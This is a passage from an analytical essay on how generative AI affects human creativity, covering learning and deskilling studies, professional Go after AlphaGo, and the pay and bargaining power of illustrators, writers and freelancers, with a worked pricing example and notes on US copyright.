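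Zoran's thesis is hard to dispute as a claim about evidence. Hofstadter stopped believing that moving music had to come from a deep source for much the same reason. But it doesn't follow that people will stop learning. Zoran would need a further premise about why people learn, and a fairly plausible one is that they learn partly for the rewards. Schools, juries and clients reward polished work partly because it has been a sign of learning, and if it stops being a sign, one reward for learning disappears.

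*Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling* (2026) describes the same problem in writing whose value depends on how someone wrote it, such as apologies, job applications and academic papers. It argues that institutions may restore some functions of such writing but not others. For example, a university that replaces essays with oral exams can still test whether a student understands the French Revolution, but the student may never have had to work out an argument on paper.

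### Achievement in a world where everything is done

The philosopher John Danaher is concerned more with achievement than with learning. In his book *Automation and Utopia* (2019), and in a 2021 paper with Sven Nyholm on what they call the achievement gap, he counts a good result as a person's achievement only if that person brought it about through their own effort or skill. A new drug is worth having whoever discovers it, but it is an achievement only for the people who discovered it. As machines do more of the work, people may get more and better cures and symphonies while contributing less to them, which could leave people with less to be proud of.

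In *The Real Threat of AI*, an essay for the Prindle Institute, Kreuder (2022) takes this to an extreme with a thought experiment called Underwhelming Utopia. In a far future, machines have ended scarcity, medicine has cured every disease, all intelligent beings live in peace, and science is complete. Creative AI has also produced so much art that anything a person makes seems derivative of something in the archive. Kreuder thinks this world is deeply unattractive, even though it has nearly everything we are trying to achieve. He compares it with Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give its users any pleasant experiences they liked. Most people say they would refuse to enter the machine, and many philosophers conclude that a good life needs more than pleasant feelings. Kreuder argues that it also needs a sense that one's actions matter and are worth doing, and that nobody in Underwhelming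 Utopia could have this sense.

But nobody in the thought experiment can cure a patient, make peace or discover a law of nature either, so the feeling that something is missing may have little to do with art. The thought experiment also assumes that a work is worth making only if it is new in history. By that standard most human creative work is already pointless, because most people's poems resemble earlier ones. Boden's twelve-year-old, who came up with Shakespeare's comparison without having read Shakespeare, did something worthwhile even though the comparison wasn't new.

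A common reply is that people still run although cars are faster, sing although they own recordings of better singers, and play chess although a phone can beat the world champion. A runner wants to cover the distance on her own legs, which a taxi cannot do for her. Danaher accepts much of this and proposes that people in an automated world could find achievement in games, where the goal is arbitrary (getting a ball into a hole) but the skill is real.

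The reply works well for activities people do for their own sake, but much less well for people whose purpose is to contribute. A researcher who has spent twenty years on a disease does not want to go on searching for a cure as a hobby after a machine has found it. Novelists are somewhere in between, since many write for pleasure but also hope to tell readers something they haven't heard. The examples also show only that an activity survives, and it can survive with far fewer people doing it. In 1906 the bandleader John Philip Sousa warned that the phonograph would end amateur music-making. Amateurs still play, but parlour pianos are rarer than they were.

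Contemporary Art Issue's *AI & Art* assumes that the urge to create will persist and asks whether human creativity will keep a place in society. INSEAD Knowledge's *AI Won't Kill Creativity* is less sure, and asks whether people will "still bother to" create. The answer depends on what people do, and one old and difficult game provides ten years of evidence.

### Go after AlphaGo

Within about a year of AlphaGo's four-to-one victory over Lee Sedol in March 2016, professional Go players could study with publicly released programs that were much stronger than any of them. Go players have kept careful records of their games for decades, so researchers can compare human play before and after these programs appeared.

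In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves from professional Go games played between 1950 and 2021. For every position, a strong program called KataGo chose the best move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the player's move. The score for a player's move is 100% minus the difference between the two estimates. For example, if KataGo's choice would win 55% of the time and the player's 52%, the player's move scores 97%. The quality of human play was nearly flat for 66 years and then rose sharply.

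Players also departed from known sequences earlier in the game. The researchers found the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody had played in any earlier game in the database. Over the years, this move had tended to come later in the game because the stock of old games kept growing, but after AlphaGo it came earlier. The researchers estimated that before AlphaGo, a new move was about 0.6 points worse than a familiar one, comparing similar players at similar stages of the game. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by about 0.6 points and new ones by about 1.1, which narrowed the gap to 0.1.

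Shin and colleagues tested in several ways whether the players had just memorised the machine's moves. They dropped every move that matched KataGo's first choice, about 40% of the total, and the rest still showed the improvement. It also appeared in moves 21 to 50, by which point 99% of games have reached a sequence nobody has played before, and in replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's line. The rise in novelty hardly changed when they added 600,000 moves from games between AI programs to the database, as if these had come before AlphaGo, so that a player who copied one would get no credit for novelty.

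These tests are fairly convincing evidence that the improvement isn't only memorisation. They don't rule out copying, since a player may remember the program's second choice, and 600,000 moves are a tiny sample of what it could play. The study also has no comparison group of professionals who had never encountered AI. But it is hard to think of anything else in 2016 and 2017 that would have suddenly improved Go players after six decades of very little change.

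Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, studied standard openings in Go, the sequences of moves in a corner that players have refined over centuries. The most popular ones quickly fell out of use, and one that professionals had almost never played rose to 18.7% of the total soon after the first public program appeared. The change was greatest among the best players, probably because the programs do not explain their moves, and it takes a strong player to work out why a move is good and what to do next. Players also spent less time on openings and more on the later stages, which nobody can prepare for in detail. They came to rely on far fewer openings, and this loss of variety is a separate problem from loss of skill.

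Professional Go players' moves can often match an AI's without the players having copied it. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that professionals copy the programs' moves instead of developing a style, and that the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, matches the AI's choice over 37% of the time. But in the data of Shin and colleagues, which cover the first 60 moves of games going back to 1950, about 40% of professional moves matched KataGo's choice, and most of those players had never seen such a program. The two figures probably come from different ways of counting.

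Shin Jin-seo said in Seoul Shinmun's *The Future of AI and Humans Depends on Coexistence* (2026) that leading Go players know most of the Go programs' best moves by heart, and that the ones who do well are those who make the moves their own. In July 2026 he beat KataGo by two games to one, with a head start of two stones. He said that winning on even terms would be impossible even if all humanity made it a goal. Memory and judgement both seem to have helped him. Korea JoongAng Daily's *'Shin-telligence' beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that he played an AI-era opening of more than 50 moves without a mistake in the second game, and later chose and won a fight that KataGo's calculations rated as a poor choice.

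### Why one champion left and another stayed

AlphaGo at first made Lee Sedol want to study Go more. He said in 2016 that its moves had made him question human creativity and wonder whether the moves he knew were the right ones. He retired in 2019, at 36, and told Yonhap that even if he became the best human player through frantic effort, there was now "an entity that cannot be defeated". In 2024 he told The New York Times that he could no longer enjoy the game. He had also been in a long dispute with the professional players' association, so AI may not have been the only reason he retired. He has since described AlphaGo more warmly, as a guide that showed the future first (Segye Ilbo, 2026).

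Lee's retirement is an example of the loss of purpose that Danaher and Kreuder describe. Shin Jin-seo, who was 15 when AlphaGo won, has responded differently. He says that players long ago gave up the idea that they had to beat AI, and that human Go is still fun in its own way. Shin can find purpose in Go without being better than a machine, whereas Lee's purpose seems to have depended on reaching the top. Perhaps people who grow up with stronger machines will find it easier to care about what they do. But two champions are not much evidence, and a list of current professionals leaves out anyone who got discouraged and quit.

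Players learn less from one another than they used to. Segye Ilbo's *Professional Players' Study Groups Wither* quotes an official of the Korean Go association as saying that the habit of studying together has gradually disappeared as AI has spread, and that one long-standing study group for professionals has declined. A commenter on the LessWrong post *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI* describes a similar change at a Go school, where reviewing games with a program displaced discussion between players. Shin also mentions that many Korean tournaments no longer exist, though he doesn't blame AI for that.

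Go differs from other creative work because its rules forbid players to consult a program during a match. Players can learn from a program beforehand, but they must then play without it, and they can lose because of something they haven't understood. An illustrator or a student faces no such rule, and can hand over exactly the part of the work that would have taught them something. The improvement in Go is strong evidence that people can learn from a machine that far surpasses them, but we can infer very little from it about what happens when people let the machine do the work.

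### When the help is taken away

Experiments on this question usually have people work with a language model and then work alone. *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar et al., 2025) reports two such experiments with 1,100 people in total, one on thinking of many ideas and one on finding the single right answer to a word puzzle. Some participants had a model that supplied answers, some had one that coached them, and others had no help. Help could improve results while people had it. In the last round, when everyone worked alone, those who had been helped did no better than those who had not, and in some comparisons did worse. Coaching did not reliably prevent this.

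Using AI can also lower people's motivation. *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports four online experiments in which 3,562 people did everyday professional tasks, such as writing a post or an email and thinking up ideas. People did better work with generative AI, but the improvement did not carry over to the next task, which they did alone. In their summary for Harvard Business Review, the researchers say that intrinsic motivation (roughly, how interesting and enjoyable people found the work) fell by 11% on average after people switched to working alone, and boredom rose by 20%. People also felt more in control when they worked alone, which makes the result less discouraging. A dull task may feel duller right after an easy one, and this effect could wear off within hours.

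*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025), a preprint from the MIT Media Lab, reports the best-known experiment on whether people feel that what they write with AI is their own. In it, 54 people wrote essays, 18 with ChatGPT, 18 with a search engine and 18 with neither. After the first session, 16 of those who had used neither said the essay was fully their own, compared with 9 of the ChatGPT users and 6 of the search engine users. Because the search engine users also felt less ownership, the effect may come from using other people's material in general. When asked to quote a sentence from what they had just written, 15 of the ChatGPT users couldn't do it correctly, compared with two in each of the other groups. All three groups were very small.

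None of these experiments lasted long enough to show that anybody lost an ability. An older study, *When ChatGPT Is Gone* (Liu et al., 2024), came closer. It followed 61 college students who did creative tasks with or without ChatGPT over several days, then tested them without it on the seventh and thirtieth days. The ChatGPT users lost their advantage and returned to their starting level, but did not fall below it. Their ideas remained similar to one another even after they stopped using the tool. Baskan recounts in *Does AI Undermine Human Creativity?* that the study became famous online for a much stronger claim, that using ChatGPT for writing or brainstorming might have done people permanent damage. The return to their starting level is, if anything, evidence against that claim, at least over a month.

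There is better evidence that using machines keeps people from learning a skill than that it makes them lose one they already have. Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assistant did not save a statistically significant amount of time. Participants who asked it to explain things did much better than those who had it write the code, but they chose how to use it, so curiosity may explain both their questions and their better results. Go professionals also improved by trying to understand what a program had suggested.

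The closest thing to a measured loss of skill comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI system to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In 1,443 examinations done without the system, experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% in the three months after. That is a large drop for such a short time, among doctors who already had the skill. But the study was not randomized, the workload may have changed too, and the study could not show whether the skill came back with practice. Spotting growths also depends more on attention than on invention. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) groups this study with the one on programmers as first signs that skill declines when assistance replaces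 practice. The two results are better treated separately, because someone who has never learned a skill may need years to learn it, while a doctor out of practice might recover in weeks.

To detect a lasting loss of creative ability, researchers would have to test people before they started using an AI model, follow them for a year or more, and test them again without it, alongside similar people who hadn't used one. The studies described here do not do this. Mikeda (2026), in *Individual Gain, Collective Loss*, proposes that regular users of AI shift mental effort toward managing the program and polishing the surface of the work, and get too little support for judging whether an idea is original. If this is right, tests that count ideas could miss the damage.

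In a Pew Research Center survey of about 5,000 American adults in June 2025, 53% said that AI would worsen people's ability to think creatively, and 16% said that it would improve it. The survey measured people's expectations, not AI's actual effect on creativity.

### Having the answer without understanding it

The economist Dani Rodrik worries more about whether people understand their ideas than about how many they have. In *Humanity may be experiencing the five stages of AI grief*, an essay that Social Europe also published in November 2026, he describes giving up the comfortable belief that people would come up with ideas and machines would carry them out. His chatbot kept suggesting different ways to frame his questions and parallels with his other projects. When he asked for unconventional answers to a shortage of carers, it proposed drafting young people into a national care corps.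 It also turned one of his manuscripts into a comedy routine that made him laugh out loud. Rodrik fears that people who hand over such work will lose the "conceptual understanding and insight" that come from doing it, a phrase he takes from a joint letter by mathematicians. He compares AI to performance-enhancing drugs, which improve results for a time but eventually harm the user.

His examples are good evidence that a chatbot can supply insights, but he does not report understanding economics any less than he did before. An earlier essay, *To work for us, AI must not think for us*, explains more explicitly how the harm would happen. He argues that when a machine thinks for us, we lose some of our ability to think and some of our incentive to learn how. The loss of incentive is more worrying, because a person who never starts learning has no skill to recover. The comparison with drugs is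 less apt, because steroids harm an athlete however hard he trains, whereas the effect of a language model seems to depend a lot on whether its user asks for an explanation or only for the result.

Mathematicians already have to deal with correct results that hardly anyone understands. The mathematics communicator Grant Sanderson wrote on Terence Tao's blog that "every AI-generated proof is born an unsolved exposition problem". In *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity*, the philosopher Duede (2026) distinguishes computation that extends what experts can do with their expertise from uses of AI that displace it. He suggests that displacement could change and perhaps diminish the value of the pursuit, even if the problems get solved. Chuma and colleagues report a similar complaint from Tao. A solution normally leads to talks, seminars and collaborations, and draws newcomers into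 the field. Tao has noticed that AI solutions often have the opposite effect, since they may come from people who can't answer questions about them.

An exposition problem can be solved, however. Tao worked through the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and published what he called a digestion, written as an exercise for himself. He came to understand the answer after it had been found, instead of while looking for it. The work took time and unusual mathematical skill, and he did it voluntarily. When hundreds of manuscripts arrive at once, as in OpenAI's October release, most will have to wait until someone wants to do the same for them.

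Rodrik recommends restraint, citing Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. The New Indian Express' *Modern-day Ulysses on AI sea* replies that Odysseus gave in and begged for release, but his crew tied him tighter. A student with a midnight deadline has nobody to hold them back. The article therefore proposes that professions require some unaided work, as aviation does. Autopilots do most of the flying, but pilots may carry passengers only if they have logged three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. Regulators could similarly require doctors, accountants and lawyers to complete a set number of cases or drafts alone.

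Such rules could probably preserve a skill in licensed professions where people would be hurt if it disappeared. They would do nothing for the amateur violinist or the teenager who might have learned to draw. Neither needs a licence, and their practice depends on still wanting to be able to play or draw themselves.

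## What happens to the income and bargaining power of creative workers?

People often spend years learning to draw, write or compose in the hope of being paid for it. If machines take the paid work, creative workers lose income first, and their skill and sense of purpose may suffer later. How much they lose depends only partly on how good the machines' work is. Machines can lower an illustrator's pay even if she loses no jobs to them, because her clients have an alternative.

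### The Turing Trap

Brynjolfsson (2022) argues in *The Turing Trap* that building humanlike machines can leave most people without power. An employer who has a machine that can do a person's task no longer needs to hire anyone for it. Workers who are easy to replace cannot demand much, and more of the gains go to the machines' owners. A government could tax the owners and share out the money, but the people who received it would no longer be needed to produce anything, so they would have little to bargain with if somebody later decided to stop the payments. They would depend on whoever controlled the machines, and because wealth tends to bring political power, they might have no way to change this.

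Brynjolfsson thinks workers keep their bargaining power when machines augment them rather than replace them, because people who are still needed can insist on a share of what they help to produce. For example, jet engines allowed each pilot to carry far more passengers, and demand for air travel grew so much that the number of pilots rose. He believes augmentation has mattered more than replacement for most of the past two centuries, during which median wages have risen more than tenfold, but he warns that this may not continue.

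He also thinks that building machines to imitate people is a poor way to create wealth. Suppose the mythical inventor Daedalus had built machines that did all the work of the ancient Greeks, from herding sheep to bleeding the sick. The Greeks would have had endless leisure, but they would still have lived with clay pots and horse-drawn carts. Most of the wealth created since then has come from goods the Greeks didn't have.

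Editors have bargaining power partly because nobody can buy the knowledge in their heads outright, so a publisher that wants to use it has to keep them reasonably content. Once knowledge is in digital form, a company can own it, copy it and do without the person it came from. Brynjolfsson made this argument before ChatGPT was released, and it now applies quite literally to writers. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that a model can learn a writer's style from their books.

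Brynjolfsson says three groups have too strong an incentive to replace people. Researchers like to imitate human abilities because they know the task is possible. Managers find it easier to put a machine into an existing job than to redesign the business. Governments often tax wages more than capital. In the United States, the top federal rate in 2021 was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains. He wants to correct these incentives, not slow the technology.

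The step from lost bargaining power to dependence is the least certain part of the argument. Pensioners in many countries produce very little, yet they have kept their pensions, largely because they vote. The earlier step, from machines substituting for workers to lower pay, requires no assumptions about politics.

### The price of a book cover

Suppose an illustrator's cover is worth 1,000 to a publisher because the book will earn that much more with it than with a plain cover. If the publisher has no other way to get a picture, it will pay her up to 1,000. She won't work for less than 200, which she could earn elsewhere in the same time. The price will be somewhere between these limits, and if the two sides settle on the midpoint, she gets 600.

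Now a generative model can produce a cover that is worth only 700 to the publisher but costs 20. The publisher gains 680 from the machine's cover, so it will hire the illustrator only if it gains at least that much from hers. The most it will pay her falls from 1,000 to 1,000 − 680 = 320. If they still split the difference, she gets 260.

In this case her cover is still better and she still gets the job, but her fee has fallen by more than half. A count of jobs would not show that loss. If she could earn 400 elsewhere, she would turn the publisher down, and the machine would replace her.

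If the illustrator uses the tool herself and her cover becomes worth 1,400, the ceiling rises to 1,400 − 680 = 720. An even split then gives her 460, which is much better than 260 but still less than the 600 she earned before the machine existed. To get back to a ceiling of 1,000, she would have to make a cover worth 1,680.

In general, the ceiling is *H* − (*M* − *c*), where *H* is the value of the human cover, *M* the value of the machine's cover and *c* its cost. This is the value the illustrator adds to what the publisher could get without her. If a better model later made covers worth 1,100 at the same cost, her ceiling would fall back to 320, even though her own covers were no worse. The tool helps her bargaining position only while it improves her work more than the publisher's alternative.

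The fee may be lower than the ceiling, however. If a hundred illustrators have the same tool and can all make the 1,400 cover, they may bid one another down towards 200, leaving the publisher with nearly all the benefit. But an illustrator who uses a tool to finish a cover in a third of the time may earn the same income at a lower fee, if she can find three times as many clients.

### One worker's substitute, another's complement

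The example covers only the effect on illustrators. A self-published novelist who could never have afforded a cover at 600 can now get one for 20, so the machine that replaces an illustrator helps her compete with authors whose publishers pay for their covers.

In *The Turing Transformation*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) reply to Brynjolfsson with cases like this. London taxi drivers used to spend three or four years memorising the city's streets. Digital maps replaced that skill and taxi drivers' wages fell, but the maps also let almost anyone with a car do similar work. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and more than ten times as many people drove for Uber alone when they wrote the paper. Machine translation on eBay threatens translators but raised sellers' exports by 17.5%, according to a study they cite. They also describe a British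 landscaper with poor writing skills whose mentor used OpenAI's technology to turn his ungrammatical email to a customer into a polite one.

They illustrate the argument with a simple model of a job with two tasks, one of which needs a rare skill. Coordinating two people is so expensive that firms hire only specialists, who do both tasks. An AI system then takes over the specialised task, and anyone can do the rest. With invented numbers that satisfy the model's conditions, a specialist who earned up to 100 now earns 84, and two other workers who each earned 50 elsewhere also earn 84 each. Total pay rises from at most 200 to 252 and becomes more equal. If every worker had been a specialist to begin with, the AI system could only have lowered pay.

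Agrawal and colleagues conclude that it makes little sense to sort technologies into those that replace people and those that augment them. Computers and the internet mostly did things that people couldn't do, so they should count as augmentation, yet they increased inequality because educated people made the best use of them. A technology's effect on inequality depends on whose skills it replaces and whose it makes more valuable.

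This is a good objection to the idea that engineers can avoid the trap by choosing the right kind of machine, but it's a much weaker answer for creative workers, who are the specialists in the story. Agrawal and colleagues say that people who make a living by writing may see their wages fall. They also make a generous assumption, that workers receive everything left of the firm's output after it pays for the AI, and they admit that the owners of the technology may have enough market power to take the gains.

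Their case that replacement can reduce inequality works best for well-paid specialists, such as doctors, but many creative workers are specialists who are not well paid. The median income of a UK author in 2022 was £7,000, according to the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*. Moving income from such authors to landscapers would not obviously make a society more equal.

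In Agrawal and colleagues' model, a firm that finds AI too expensive to adopt can still use it as a threat, and skilled workers may have to accept lower pay. Brynjolfsson agrees on this point, and the cover example also shows it.

### Freelance writing and translation

Freelance marketplaces are a good place to look for early effects because clients buy small pieces of work and can stop at any time. Most of the studies use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in jobs that a new model can do with the change over the same period in jobs that it can't, so that a general slump isn't mistaken for an effect of AI. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) applies this method to the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and finds that demand fell substantially in the parts of one marketplace where ChatGPT could do the work.

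*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) collects results from several studies. In one, by Demirci and colleagues, postings for writing and coding jobs that a model could do fell by 21% compared with jobs that need more manual work, and postings for image creation fell by 17% after image generators arrived. Hui and colleagues found that freelancers in artistic occupations, including high-quality ones, lost both work and earnings. Teutloff and colleagues found the sharpest declines in short jobs in fields such as writing and translation. Demand rose for skilled freelancers in work that complements AI, such as machine-learning programming, but fell for beginners in the same work.

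These results fit the first steps of Brynjolfsson's argument quite well. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes research in which some freelancers left writing and translation, but jobs there disappeared even faster, so those who stayed had to compete harder. In the cover example, that would push the illustrator's fee from the middle of the range towards the bottom.

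Most of this research covers the first year or two after ChatGPT's release. In *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026) compared the tasks people use ChatGPT for with the work clients request on Upwork, a large freelance marketplace. Between early 2023 and 2025, postings for content writing, such as blog posts and marketing copy, fell at more than twice the rate of postings overall. Their share of all postings then fell from about 1.8% in the first half of 2025 to 1.3% a year later. Over the same year, the share for art and illustration slipped from about 1.2% to 1.1%, while video and animation grew from 8.6% to 10%.

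The researchers work for OpenAI and Upwork, which would both like to show that AI and freelancers go well together, and they call their results descriptive. Of the 63 kinds of work they matched, 43 followed the pattern one would expect if people were doing the work themselves with ChatGPT. These had either a large share of ChatGPT use and a shrinking share of postings, or the reverse. Web development, one of the 20 exceptions, lost more of its share of postings than any other kind of work in the past year, although it accounts for less than half a percent of ChatGPT conversations. Clients may be building websites with other AI programs, or there may be another explanation.

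Chin and colleagues also found that clients offered about 52% more for fixed-price projects that involved AI than for other projects in the same category and month. Clients could be paying more for people who can do more, but the projects may simply be bigger. The 52% is based on the amounts clients posted, which freelancers didn't necessarily receive.

*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh. Twenty-one used generative AI in their work, and sixteen, including thirteen of those users, said it was replacing human work. One designer said that a logo used to take three to five days and that AI can now produce one in at most 15 minutes. That saving is a large advantage for a designer whose rivals still need three days. Once they all have the same program, clients learn that a logo takes 15 minutes, and some will want to pay less. A designer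 who refuses to use the program still has to compete with those who do.

### Markets for pictures

In December 2022, a stock-image website announced that artists could sell AI images if they labelled them, but it kept AI images out of some of its markets, according to the Ryan Institute's *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (2026). This provides an unusually clean test, because the markets that excluded AI images indicate what would have happened in the others without them.

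In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) used this difference to estimate the effect of AI. They found that buyers treated AI images as a substitute for other images, and that increased competition drove out some of the human work. But the quality and variety of the images on sale rose, so buyers gained while many artists probably lost. Stock images are about the easiest pictures to replace, because a buyer who needs a photograph of a handshake will usually accept any decent one, whoever took it.

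*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* follows artists who were already on Pixiv, a website for art in the style of Japanese comics and animation, when a prominent image generator launched, and who didn't adopt AI as their main tool. Illustrators posted considerably less after the launch. Viewers also bookmarked illustrations less often, which hurts artists who depend on an online following for their income. Comic artists cut back less, apparently because image generators struggle to keep the style and characters the same from one panel to the next. That may change, since developers are working on the problem.

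Data from freelance and image markets give fairly strong evidence that generative models have replaced some paid creative work. The evidence about the income of whole professions is weaker, because marketplace data can show that a copywriter got fewer jobs there but not whether she found better ones elsewhere.

### What novelists report, and a forecast for music

The University of Cambridge surveyed 258 published novelists in the UK, as well as agents and publishing staff, between February and May 2025. Of the novelists, 39% said generative AI had already reduced their income, 85% expected it to in future, and 51% thought AI was likely to replace their work entirely. The novelists thought romance writers were in most danger, and two thirds of everyone surveyed called romance writers "extremely threatened".

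These figures measure different things, and the headlines mostly used the least informative one, because novelists know their own income but can't know whether AI will replace them. Even the 39% is a judgement about causes, since a novelist who gets fewer commissions than last year can rarely find out why. People who have lost work may also be more willing to answer a survey about AI. Still, the survey's explanation is plausible. Novelists can lose income to AI even though it can't yet write a decent novel, because few of them live on their novels. Many rely on freelance copywriting or translation, which have declined on the marketplaces.

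Some in the trade expect AI to write the novels themselves next. Tracy Chevalier, who wrote *Girl with a Pearl Earring*, compares human books to hand-knitted jumpers, which most people admire but don't buy because machine-made ones are cheaper. Bluemoose Books, a small publisher, plans to put a stamp on its covers saying it doesn't use AI. *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI* (Makridis, 2026) argues that such labels become economically important if audiences value human work. In the example, a trusted label raises *H*, but only for buyers who care whether a person wrote the book, and only if cheats can't use it.

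The most quoted figure for music comes from CISAC, the international confederation of the societies that collect royalties for authors and composers. In a December 2024 study, it predicted that AI would put 24% of music creators' income at risk by 2028. CISAC campaigns for stronger copyright, so it has an interest in a high figure. The prediction also can't be checked just by watching whether music royalties rise or fall. If royalties would have grown by 40% without AI and grow by only 10% with it, composers will have lost about a fifth of what they would have earned. A better check would be to compare income from kinds of music that AI replaces easily, such as background tracks for videos, with income from kinds that it doesn't, such as concerts. Until somebody does this, the 24% shouldn't be quoted as an actual loss.

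### Young workers in exposed jobs

Economists know much more about ordinary employees than about composers or illustrators, because employers keep payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use the payroll company ADP's records on 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month, up to June 2026. They sort occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could affect. Software development and customer service are among the jobs they look at most closely.

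They find no sign that AI is causing widespread job losses. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed group of jobs. But the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The exposed jobs therefore had 19% fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the others. The gap was 15% a year earlier. Older workers had no comparable gap.

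The gap arose because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed those they already had. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them. Where they mostly use it to help with a task, employment was flat or rose, especially among experienced workers. Base pay has hardly moved, which is not quite what we would expect from the bargaining example. Employers may find it easier to hire fewer people than to pay them less, or the effect on pay may come later. The pay figures also leave out bonuses.

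Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. Before adjustments, employment of young workers grew about 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. (This comparison differs slightly from the one that gives 19%.) Adjusting for how much people can work from home reduces the difference to 15 points, and adjusting for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation reduces it to 9. With both adjustments and one for interest rates, it is 8 points, which is no longer statistically significant. Young graduates may have struggled for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI may also be best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education hides part of its effect. According to the summary published with the paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026),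 the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys.

Working from home may explain more of the fall in junior hiring than AI does. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that the jobs most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do at home, with a correlation of 0.77 between the two rankings. Employers may prefer experienced workers for these jobs because beginners are harder to supervise and learn more slowly when their managers never meet them. Lambert and Schindler used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings from the United States, the UK, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. They compared highly exposed occupations with much less exposed ones and found that exposure to AI and exposure to home working, taken separately, each predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the share of new hires who were juniors. When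 they analysed both together, the effect of home working remained, but the effect of AI shrank and was often indistinguishable from zero.

The timing gives some support to this view. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, a response to Lambert and Schindler, notes that the share of juniors among new hires began to fall in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT's release. The New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, also finds that remote work has contributed to young graduates' troubles. But Forked Lightning argues that the two explanations may be connected, because remote work turned junior jobs into separate tasks that arrive and leave through a computer, the form in which a machine can most easily take them over.

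It is hard to say who is right, partly because the two studies measure different things. Lambert and Schindler look at the share of juniors among new hires up to 2025, while the ADP figures are counts of young employees up to mid-2026, and AI models improved a lot in between. Brynjolfsson and colleagues arrived at 15 points using Lambert and Schindler's own measure of home working. Some of the 19% is probably due to AI, but the evidence so far doesn't show how much.

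The payroll study also covers only full-time employees, so it misses nearly all novelists and most illustrators. Remote work, however, is a poor explanation for what happened to freelancers, because Upwork's clients hired people they never met long before the pandemic, and illustrators who upload pictures to Pixiv have no office to return to. The freelance evidence is therefore better for identifying the cause, even though it covers far fewer workers.

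The loss of entry-level creative jobs also matters because beginners learn their profession in them. A young writer paid to write product descriptions learns to meet deadlines and tighten sentences. If employers stop buying such work from beginners, the profession may still look healthy for years because its experienced workers remain.

### When nobody pays for the practice

Wade (2024) argues in *Is AI a Threat to Human Creativity?*, an essay on the website of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, that lost income is central to the threat AI poses to creativity. He separates a direct threat, that machines become so good that human work no longer matters, from an "instrumental" threat, that businesses use cheap machines for jobs that used to pay creative people. He thinks the direct threat is negligible because one person's creativity doesn't use up another's, just as Bach did not prevent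 Vivaldi from composing. But Wade thinks the instrumental threat is real and already here.

Wade treats creativity as a propensity to actually make things, and not only as a talent. A copywriter who loses her job keeps her talent and has more free time, but she will probably spend that time on whatever pays the rent, so her creativity in Wade's sense declines. A machine can replace her even if it writes less well than she does, because it only has to be good enough for a website or an advertisement, where the client wants customers and not art. Wade imagines a future with many weekend watercolourists and a small elite of artists whose work people value partly because a human made it.

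Losing paid work may not always mean creating less. Commercial work also uses up time and energy, and the novelists with a median income of £7,000 evidently don't write mainly for the money. Some people who lose a job writing press releases may write more of what they care about, if they can afford to. Wade accepts that this could happen in an economy where nobody has to work to survive, but says we don't live in one.

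The evidence from Pixiv only partly supports Wade. Illustrators created less, or at least posted less, after the image generator arrived. But viewers also gave them less attention, which is scarce even when the art is free. Bach and Vivaldi had few enough rivals that people could listen to both. An illustrator who shares a website with a virtually unlimited supply of machine-made pictures may lose her audience as well as her clients, and this restores some of the direct threat that Wade dismisses.

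### Copyright and contracts

Several rules and agreements have limited the harm so far, mostly in the United States. Each is easier to understand if you identify which number it changes in the cover example.

American copyright law protects only works with a human author. A federal appeals court confirmed this in March 2025, when it ruled against Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist who had named his program as the sole author of a picture. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in March 2026. The US Copyright Office also says that typing a prompt doesn't by itself make someone the author of the result, although a person can own what they add or change. A publisher that uses an unaltered machine cover may therefore be unable to stop a rival from copying it. If this makes the machine's cover worth 500 instead of 700, the most that the publisher will pay the illustrator rises from 320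 to 520. The rule benefits illustrators in this case, though it wasn't designed to protect their fees. It does little for work that nobody would bother to copy, such as a banner for next week's sale, and a publisher can get some protection by having an employee rework the picture.

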